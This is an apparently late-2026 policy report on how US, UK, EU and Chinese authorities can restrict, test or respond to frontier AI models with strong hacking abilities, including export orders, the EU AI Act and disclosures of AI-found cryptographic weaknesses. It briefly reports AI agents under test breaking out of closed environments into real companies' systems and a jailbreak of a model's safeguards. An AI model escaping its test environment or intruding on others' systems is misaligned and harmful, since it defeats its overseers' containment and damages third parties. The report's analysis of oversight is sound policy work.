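Cutting off banks' access to a model that is good at hacking would be the wrong remedy, because banks would lose a tool for finding their own flaws while criminals could go on using the model or a similar one. Supplier rules are meant to keep services reliable for banks, but the danger here comes from other users. The rules might still help regulators find out about a model earlier. If Britain designated a developer under them, regulators could ask how it planned to warn financial customers before a release, although the developer might argue that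 its other test results were irrelevant to the services it provides to those customers.

The June order against Fable 5 shows the limit of sector regulators' authority. Bessent was leading the response to Mythos, but the government needed the Commerce Department's export controls to stop Fable 5.

### Who got the model for defence

Glasswing gave some large banks an advantage over smaller ones. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in late April that banks of all sizes were worried about access to Mythos. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) promised to keep banks informed about new risks but did not offer them the model, which the Fed had no power to distribute.

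*The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Fed also went without access to the model for at least three months after the April meeting. The Treasury was seeking access in April, and the OCC was running its own trial by May. While the Fed lacked access, large banks with the model could learn more about the threat from their own tests than the Fed could tell them.

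Several steps from June onwards were meant to help. Anthropic expanded Glasswing, the June 2 order told CISA to help small operators get defensive tools, and Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse, opened in July. Anthropic and OpenAI added cyber services for security professionals in the autumn. It is unclear how many small banks or utilities gained access through any of these.

Access would not solve their whole problem. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, told Kutler and Weldon (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos*, that most institutions have nothing built to handle the number of flaws these models find. Attackers have an easier job because they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect every system all the time. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of a complete attack at about $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos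 Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models.

Giving the model to small banks' suppliers may be more effective than giving it to the banks themselves. A community bank usually rents its main software and cannot repair it, but the supplier can fix a flaw once for all its customers. Broadridge, which provides technology to much of the financial industry, joined Glasswing in June and began using the models on its own systems. Aldasoro and colleagues give an economic reason for coordinating such work: a firm that finds a flaw in shared software bears the cost, but every user benefits, so firms left to themselves will probably search too little.

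Bank regulators can encourage banks' suppliers to find and fix flaws by examining them. Small water and power companies also depend on a few equipment makers, but their regulators have no comparable right to inspect those makers, so the utilities have to rely on the makers to find and fix flaws voluntarily.

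## What the United Kingdom and the European Union can do

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to make a developer withdraw an AI model from the EU market. No British authority has a comparable power, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview months before the Commission gained any legal right to demand access to the model.

### AISI's tests and the April letter

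AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests unreleased models by agreement with developers. It has no legal powers of its own, so it cannot demand access, delay a launch or make a developer improve its safeguards. Its influence depends on what developers and ministers do with its findings.

On April 15, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall used findings on the model to warn business leaders in an open letter. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* quotes her as writing that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". She asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, rehearse their response to an attack and consider buying insurance.

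The letter sounds more alarming than AISI's conclusion, which covered only small, weakly defended networks. The two are compatible, because Kendall was comparing the model with earlier ones. Her advice was sensible whether or not the model could beat an alert defender, but it was only advice, and it was addressed only to companies that might be attacked.

### British powers and their limits

Ministers who wanted to go further than a warning would have to adapt laws written for other purposes.

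The UK's newest measure is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025 and not yet law when Kendall wrote. It would extend the 2018 rules on essential services, such as energy and water, to data centres, outsourced IT providers and critical suppliers. As introduced, it would make these companies report a significant incident within 24 hours and give a fuller account within 72. Ministers could also order a regulated company to take particular steps if a breach of its systems, or the threat of one, endangered national security. CISA can give such orders only to federal agencies, but a UK minister who learned of a model like Mythos could arguably use the bill's powers to make water companies patch faster before anyone attacked them. That order would protect the water companies but would not restrict the model. Many of the bill's duties also need further regulations before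 they apply.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or undo a deal that gives somebody control of a company or a valuable asset, if the deal could endanger national security. Assets include software and trade secrets, and a licence to use them can count as control. In 2022 the government used the act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. It could also stop a hostile buyer from licensing a British developer's model weights. Ministers can freeze a deal during an initial review of up to 30 working days and a full assessment of up to 75 more. But the act applies only to transactions, so ministers could not use it simply because a developer had made its own model better at hacking. A lawyer might argue that each business customer acquires a right to use the model, but ministers would then have to review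 each subscription separately.

British export control resembles the American system in some ways. Officials can tell an exporter that it needs a licence for an unlisted item, for example if the item may have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. The control list also covers software specially designed to create or deliver certain hacking tools. That probably does not cover a general-purpose model, but it might cover one that a developer trained specifically for attack. The bigger limit is that export control applies only to items leaving Britain, so it could restrict a developer that kept its weights in London but could not stop an American company from serving British users. Britain also has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so a foreign engineer working in London could usually see the weights without a licence.

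Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 comes closest to a stop order. It allows emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including banning an activity or taking property. The government has to show four things:

- An emergency is happening or about to happen. This means a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment in Britain, or to its security through war or terrorism. Serious disruption to money, energy, health services or communications can count as damage to human welfare.
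- The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or reduce the harm.
- The need is urgent.
- Existing laws would be too slow or might not be effective enough.

Ministers could issue such regulations within hours. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used Part 2, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. A test report like AISI's on Mythos Preview probably would not show that an emergency was about to happen, but intelligence about a planned attack on hospitals might. Even then, the regulations could apply to a foreign developer's British office or the internet providers that carry its service, but not to its servers in Virginia.

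### The EU's duties on powerful models

The EU's AI Act has rules written for frontier models, with the heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level or of learning that it will. The definition that accompanies artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread widely, with significant effects on the EU market. Serious help with cyberattacks is a clear example.

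Since August 2025 developers of these models have had four main duties, which activeMind.legal's *Article 55* also sets out in part. They must:

- test the model, including by simulating attacks and misuse
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from intruders.

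Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice and Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Signatories define their own tiers of risk, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must describe capabilities no current model has, and developers should estimate when their models might exceed the highest tier, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Such an estimate could give officials months of warning, which no American rule does, although the developer still decides where each tier begins.

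The act's rules on general-purpose models apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, so a model that a developer withholds may fall outside them. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations in which American companies were prominent. It could have argued then that it had not offered the model in Europe. That argument became harder to make in June, when Anthropic extended access to organisations in more than 15 countries.

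### Incident reports and expert alerts

The act does not give a number of days for incident reports, but the code of practice does. The time runs from when a developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

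A developer can complete these initial reports later. As in California, discovering a dangerous capability is not enough to require a report, because the act defines a serious incident by the harm that follows.

Trowers & Hamlins, a British law firm, wrote that no law compelled OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach. That may be true of public disclosure, but OpenAI may have had to report the breach to the AI Office. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, so a five-day reporting deadline would have fallen on July 25. Whether a report was required depends on how serious the breach was and whether the act covers internal tests.

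Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before the public found out, according to Euronext. OpenAI probably gave them about a day's notice, since it disclosed its incident publicly on July 21.

The Commission's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also warn it of a danger. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel does not have to wait for an incident, so a published test of hacking ability could be enough. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a simple majority of the panel's members must agree, which is 31 people when the panel is full. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can investigate without one.

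### The Commission's powers, from questions to fines

Amendments in July 2026 postponed other parts of the AI Act but kept the August 2 start date for the powers over general-purpose models. The rules for "high-risk" systems, for example, now start in December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

| Step | What has to be true | What the Commission can do | Estimated time |
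|---|---|---|---|
| Request information | It needs the information to check compliance | Demand documents and answers | One to three months |
| Evaluate the model | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Test the model, with access to its weights if needed | One to three months |
| Demand measures | The developer has broken certain duties, or an evaluation has raised a serious concern | Require compliance or stronger safeguards | Weeks to months |
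| Restrict, withdraw or recall | The step is "necessary and appropriate" | Take the model off the EU market | Weeks to months |
| Fine | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | One to two years |

The law sets almost none of these times, so the estimates are based on the European Commission's early practice and on similar cases. The Commission may also talk to the developer before any of these steps. It describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

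The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult the board of member-state representatives before an evaluation. The Commission then sets a deadline for access. It can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the developer turn off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. These powers would have mattered in the spring, when the Commission had no access to Mythos. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said then that it would obtain access "if needed" once its powers began, IAPP reported.

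*Article 93* lets the European Commission demand changes to enforce the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which are mostly about documentation and representation in the EU, but it does not mention the duty in Article 55 to reduce systemic risks. To demand better safeguards against hacking, the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model first. The power to withdraw a model has no such condition, so the Commission could try to use it directly, but a court would ask why a milder measure was not enough. Article 93's term for all of these measures, "requests", is misleading because a developer that refuses one risks a fine.

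Fines are slow because the European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to send its preliminary findings and hear the developer before it decides. The developer gets at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for refusing to provide information, but the article sets the same 3% ceiling for every breach. A contested case may take about two years. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and did not fine the company until December 2025.

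### The emergency route

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains procedural rules that took effect on August 10, includes a much faster power. Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient before a full investigation. If officials already had that evidence, they could probably act within days.

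This is the nearest European equivalent of the June letter to Anthropic. It has a better basis for covering hosted models, because the act applies to a model's supply for use in the EU and does not require an export. But a model can be dangerous without breaking the law. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, strengthened its protections and published a summary of the risks. If those steps satisfied Article 55, the Commission would have no infringement to act on, regardless of Astra's hacking ability.

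A developer could also argue that the Commission has no power to impose interim bans, a question no court has settled. The AI Act lets the Commission write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, but it does not mention interim bans. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the new rule only sets out when it may do so urgently.

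Staffing may limit the AI Office as much as the law does. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers began, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

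The summer's break-ins during tests were the European Commission's first serious case. By August 26, it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On October 9, the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control over models, according to the Commission.

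The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) noted that the case raises doubts about whether the act covers models that escape from a test.

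On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisation.

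By then more than four months had passed since the Commission first heard of the incidents. That would be far too slow if attackers were already using a model, but it matters less for this inquiry, which is mainly about whether the companies test their models safely. The intrusions also appear to have ended before the Commission heard of them, so there was probably no ongoing attack that an urgent order could have stopped. Anthropic, for example, found its cases only by reviewing records of past tests.

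### Whether the research exemption covers the tests

The companies' best legal defence is that the act does not cover research. Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, unless the testing takes place "in real world conditions". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, including both exclusions.

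Whether the Article 2(8) exclusion applies depends largely on when a model went on sale in the EU. OpenAI's agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26, about two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. If the model was on sale in the EU by then, the exclusion no longer covered tests of it. The exclusion is more likely to cover the prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release. Anthropic's first cases involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Trowers & Hamlins, so they may also need to be divided by model.

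The Commission might argue that agents attacking a real company were being tested in real-world conditions, but the act's definition of such testing weakens that argument. It describes a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, run outside a laboratory to gather data. Neither developer set out to run such a trial, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside a closed environment.

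Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it requires developers to reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that this duty applies throughout the life of any model the act covers, including before release. On this view, a developer can break the rules by testing carelessly, even if testing itself is exempt. People familiar with the inquiry similarly described the incidents to Bloomberg as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research.

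Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, also concludes that a model a company uses only internally can fall under the act, unless the model's only purpose is scientific research. Tests before any such use are probably outside the act, in Pistillo's view. The act could therefore cover a company that uses a new model to write its software, but might not cover one that is still testing the model.

The Commission's case looks reasonable for models already on sale but weak for the prototype. OpenAI could also object that the Commission had no power to impose fines until August 2, about three weeks after the breach, although the duties had applied for almost a year. If the exemption covers the tests, the EU will have strong powers over models on its market but very little control over the testing stage, when the summer's accidents happened.

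### Who does what inside the EU

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. National market regulators can ask it to act but cannot order a developer to withdraw a model under those rules. This avoids 27 different decisions about the same model.

Member states do most of the other work. Each runs its own CERT, and national authorities supervise hospitals, power companies and other essential services under an EU directive called NIS2. These organisations must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires software makers to report flaws that attackers are using. One EU network connects the national CERTs, and another, EU-CyCLoNe, connects the officials who manage large cyber crises. Both help governments share information, but neither can order a government to act. The EU agency ENISA supports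 both networks and advises the Commission.

The AI Act explicitly leaves national security to the member states. A French intelligence agency that learned of a dangerous model would have no duty under the act to tell the AI Office. The act also excludes AI systems that governments use solely for military or national security purposes.

In an emergency, these bodies would therefore depend on one another. The Commission could take a model off the EU market, but it could not make a Spanish hospital install a patch. That would fall to Spain's authorities, which could press the hospital to patch but had no power to restrict the model. A ban would also do little against criminals outside the EU, who could keep using the model against European targets after the hospital's own security team had lost access to it. Using both sets of powers together requires the kind of cooperation Virkkunen stressed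 in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, in which the Commission works with member states, developers and industry.

### China's emergency plan

China has put AI into its general emergency system in advance. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues explain that the country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding and rescuing people, and rebuilding. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the same phases to generative AI. The guidelines set four levels of severity and include cyberattacks generated by AI.

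This spares officials from having to argue about whether emergency law covers an AI incident, as British ministers would under the Civil Contingencies Act. Chinese regulators also require security assessments before many public AI services can launch. But Zhang and colleagues find that these rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures to prevent a catastrophe are still underdeveloped. They recommend that China require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards at each capability threshold, much as signatories to the EU's code of practice have already agreed to do.

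## Sharing warnings and models among allies

British and European officials can use their powers only against dangers they know about, and most frontier AI developers are American. When an American model shows a dangerous cyber capability, allied governments may want a warning, the technical evidence, or access to the model. Allies do not all get the same treatment. By December 3, 2026, Britain had received classified information about a weakness in widely used encryption, while Germany's cyber agency was still reviewing the claims.

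### Who controls what allies receive

Warnings are the easiest thing to share. National CERTs send them to one another directly and through an international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. The sender usually marks a message with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol. Red limits the message to its recipients, amber to people in their organisation and its clients who need to know, and green to their wider professional community, while a message marked clear can go to anyone. The labels have no legal force, but a team that ignores them will probably receive fewer messages.

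Technical evidence is harder to share because intelligence agencies often classify it. The United States and Britain have exchanged signals intelligence under the UKUSA agreement since 1946. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined later, forming the group known as the Five Eyes. The American and British governments published the early text in 2010. It covers the results of codebreaking against foreign communications and the methods used. Either side may withhold a method if its interests require it, but it must tell the other. The text also restricts each side's dealings with third countries. The current terms are secret, but if they are similar, Britain could not pass an American finding to France or Germany without American consent.

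The agreement is much better suited to sharing a weakness in encryption than a test report on a new AI model. The published text does not obviously require the NSA to tell its partners that an American company's model has become good at hacking. The alliance also does not bind companies, and membership did not give Australia early notice of the Medicare breach.

Developers control access to their models unless a government intervenes. The American and British testing institutes agreed to work together in April 2024, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A wider network of institutes began in November 2024. Its members included Australia, Canada, France, Japan and the European Commission, but not New Zealand. Members can compare testing methods freely, but an institute would normally need the developer's permission to show another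 country an unreleased model or confidential results.

### The December 2026 cryptography disclosures

Cryptography keeps data private and proves that a website or software update is genuine. Two widely used methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. Organisations had been switching to the new standards slowly, partly because nobody has yet built such a computer.

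During 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, explained that the weaknesses lie in the mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The two companies reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. News of the discoveries spread in this order:

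- **From the summer:** Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google tell the NSA and CAISI that they are making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The administration asks them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them do.
- **November 30:** Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on the newer, post-quantum kind of cryptography. This research is unrelated to the secret findings, but it adds to the confusion later in the week.
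- **December 2:** the NSA advises operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. It discloses that AI companies have reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", in the notice quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Late that night Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies urge everyone to switch.
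- **December 3:** Britain's NCSC confirms the discovery, and the prime minister's office agrees with the NSA that it may pose a serious risk, though not an imminent one, as reported in The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).
- **December 5:** Anthropic and OpenAI confirm publicly that their researchers found the weaknesses. The White House circulates their statement with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe this as a coordinated effort to calm fears about encryption.

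The public still does not know which algorithms are affected, and the companies are withholding how and exactly when the models found the weaknesses. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

### Who was told, and who was not

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse gave no date for the briefing in that account, so Britain may have known for months or only days. Questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were for the NSA to answer, as one would expect when a Five Eyes partner handles another member's secret.

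Canada, Australia and New Zealand may have heard in the same way, but Whitehouse spoke only for Britain. AISI may not have heard before December, since the companies and VandeHei named only American bodies as recipients of the reports.

Some private companies knew more than allied governments did. Cloudflare carries and protects a large share of web traffic, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on December 2 that the company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details. The next day, Germany's cyber agency said that it saw no immediate large-scale threat and was reviewing claims that encryption had been broken, according to EUalive's *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears*. The review suggests that the agency had not been fully briefed.

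Other European officials also had to assess the risk and reassure the public without reliable information, according to Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. European governments were discussing the American warning with one another, and the Commission was consulting internally. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium, asked whether outsiders would ever see the algorithms and expected Europe to get the most important information late. The report compares this with the spring, when Europe had to interpret partial news about Mythos from the US. Britain was better informed both times, because AISI had tested Mythos Preview and the NCSC had heard about the encryption weakness from its US partner.

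### A warning without the evidence

The American government's message was unclear even to those it warned. The NSA's notice called the threat significant, but a second statement it issued with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters, whose reporting EUalive carried, could not reconcile the two.

The two statements can both be true. The NSA pointed out that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit this year may still expose a secret that must be kept for ten years. But a foreign official who had only those statements could not tell which to give more weight. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell to a two-year low on December 3.

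The warning was still useful because the remedy was already public. An operator in Spain can adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing why the old methods are weak. A government that hears only that a model has found serious zero-days in common software can do much less, because its operators need to know which product to patch or disconnect. Withholding the evidence in December therefore harmed allies less than it would have with an ordinary software flaw.

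Without the evidence, officials found it harder to decide how fast to move and where to start. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC, which had been briefed, kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030. Whitehouse added that these deadlines "aren't optional" and that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. The companies may be moving sooner only because two rich technology companies can change their systems faster than a whole country can, or they may take the weaknesses more seriously than the NCSC does. Officials who haven't seen the evidence can't tell which explanation is right.

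The NSA could not have imposed a faster schedule on allies, because its director can give orders only about American national security systems. Those systems already faced a January 1 deadline under the agency's own cryptographic rules. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA also told operators to build in the ability to replace one algorithm with another. That advice is useful to any country, because the next weakness might affect the new standards.

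### How the June order treated allies

In December the US government warned its allies' citizens along with its own, but in June it cut off the allies' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The export-control letter that took the models offline made no exception for allied governments or their testers, so any allied ministry or agency that had been using either one as a customer lost access.

AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Its British staff were foreign nationals under the letter, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let them continue with either model. AISI was running cyber evaluations of Mythos 5 in July, so any interruption lasted weeks at most. But an independent opinion would have been most useful during those weeks, because Anthropic and US officials were arguing about how good Fable 5's safeguards were.

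The first relief did little for allies. According to press accounts, the list that Commerce approved on June 26 covered American companies and federal agencies. Commerce could have exempted the governments of close allies from the start. Export rules often distinguish between countries, and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule gave 18 allies and partners better terms than other countries.

AI was a main subject when G7 leaders met days after the order. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes the worry that Washington could turn off models that other countries depended on. On June 30, the day Commerce lifted the controls, the Euronews opinion article *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026) urged Europe to respond. In October, Reiners (2026) argued in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the brief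 shutdown had increased Europe's desire for "AI sovereignty", meaning less reliance on American systems. If allies build or buy alternatives, American export controls will give Washington less power over them in the next emergency.

### The Five Eyes statement of June 22

The Five Eyes issued a joint warning about frontier AI while both models were still offline. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes its main message: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The alliance asked world leaders and businesses to assess the risks and act quickly, before malicious actors could exploit software in ways that might affect national defence. It told boards to make sure their defences would work during a real incident and to use AI deliberately to strengthen them.

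This was advice to other people, and it did not commit the five governments to warn one another about a dangerous model within a set time or to give one another's defenders access to it. The advice to use AI for defence was also awkwardly timed, because an American order was then keeping two of the strongest models from defenders in all five countries.

### Whether a developer may show a model to a foreign government first

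The unpublished American framework could affect allies more often than export orders do, because it applies before developers release a model. The public documents contain some evidence about whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, but not enough to be sure.

A developer that takes part in the process under the June 2 order chooses its trusted partners together with the US government, so it would need that government's agreement to include a foreign government. The order does not prohibit a separate arrangement with an institute such as AISI, but the limits on access during the American review might make foreign testers wait until that review ends.

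Experience since August suggests that there is no complete ban. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, so a developer can still give British testers access that ordinary customers do not get. But this does not show that British testers can have a model before the NSA has finished with it.

The NSA's informal influence may matter more than the text. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A developer waiting for the NSA's approval would be unwise to give the same model to a foreign government without asking. Allies could then learn of a dangerous model only when the US government chose to tell them, even if no rule prevented the developer from telling them itself.

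### How widely to share

Secrecy gives defenders time to replace a country's cryptography, which takes years. Once a method for attacking encryption is public, every hostile intelligence service can use or improve it. Some US intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and make progress of its own. Each additional government that holds the details increases the risk of a leak.

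But even if fewer allies are told, the developers themselves remain the most obvious target. They are largely responsible for their own security, and Anthropic and OpenAI said in December that they had tightened it around their most capable models. The secret may also be short-lived. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If a rival is likely to find the same weakness within a year or two, allies who hear late lose much of the time that secrecy was supposed to provide.

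The NSA and GCHQ both defend networks and break codes, so they face the same conflict of interest here as with software flaws. While only they and a few companies understood the weakness, they could in principle have used it against countries that had not been told, including European allies. There is no public evidence that they did. But because the NSA decides when to issue a warning, European officials have some reason to doubt that its warnings always come as early as they could.

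Anthropic had been much more open in the summer. On July 28, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had developed with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped other researchers and endangered nobody. In December, however, people were still relying on the affected algorithms, which is a good reason to keep the methods secret.

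That is a weaker reason for withholding the algorithms' names from allied cyber agencies, which have to decide what to replace first. Prince had already told the public to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was vulnerable. A confidential list would have added little to what attackers could guess, but a German or French agency could have used it to check whether that assumption was right.

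When ordinary software has a flaw, the maker can often protect every country at once by releasing a patch worldwide. Allies need the details earlier only if their operators have to disconnect or shield something before the patch is ready. A flaw is harder to handle when the maker cannot fix it quickly and hospitals or power companies in many countries use the product. If only the Five Eyes know about it, everyone else stays exposed and cannot take precautions. Sending a short confidential warning to the national CERTs of the countries that use the product, with instructions on what to isolate but no details of how the attack works, would protect those countries at much less risk than sending them the exploit.

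## Who coordinates the response, and what exercises found

Since 2016 the United States has had a standing arrangement for coordinating its response to serious cyber incidents, but it has none for an AI model that is dangerously good at hacking and has not yet played a part in an attack. Several departments led parts of the response to such models in 2026, and in October President Trump created a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. The task force has no known legal power of its own to stop a model or order a repair. Tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an invented crisis, exposed some of the same problems, although the real officials in 2026 sometimes acted very differently from the players.

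### How the government handles a cyber incident

President Barack Obama set up the arrangement in July 2016 with Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41). The Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) names a lead agency for each of three kinds of work:

- The FBI leads the "threat response". It collects evidence, works out who is responsible and looks for ways to disrupt the attackers.
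- The Department of Homeland Security, now acting through CISA, leads the "asset response". It helps victims protect their systems and looks for others exposed to the same flaw.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. It brings together what agencies know about the threat and identifies what they still need to find out.

A federal agency that is attacked manages the effects on its own work, while a private company normally does this without government involvement. The agency that first hears of an incident must quickly notify the others that need to know.

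The Cyber Response Group, a White House committee under the National Security Council (NSC), coordinates policy. Its usual members include the Treasury, Commerce, the FBI, the CIA and the NSA, according to the Obama administration's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). A Cyber Unified Coordination Group coordinates operations during a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or certain other interests. A unified coordination group forms when the NSC's senior committees or the Cyber Response Group order it, or when any two participating agencies request it. The government formed one after the SolarWinds breach in December 2020.

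A coordination group brings agencies together but gives them no new powers. If its members agreed that a model should go offline, Commerce would still have to send the export-control letter and would need the legal authority to do so.

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan sets out how agencies, companies and state governments should work together under the directive, PPD-41. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, covers incidents at level 2 or above on a federal severity scale. An incident at level 3 counts as significant and normally brings in the full coordination arrangement. CISA says the plan is not a step-by-step manual, and nobody outside the federal government has to follow it. PYMNTS reported that the Trump administration later planned to review and possibly revise PPD-41, so some details may have changed.

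### A plan that waits for an incident

Under PPD-41, an incident is normally an event that is endangering a computer or network, or is about to. The definition can also include a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit, so a zero-day that Mythos Preview found could count before anyone used it. A lawyer might argue that the Fable 5 jailbreak counted too, because the definition mentions weaknesses in "internal controls". But a model's general skill at hacking is neither an event on a network nor a flaw in a particular system, so an official who read Mythos Preview's test results in April would have struggled to place them on the severity scale.

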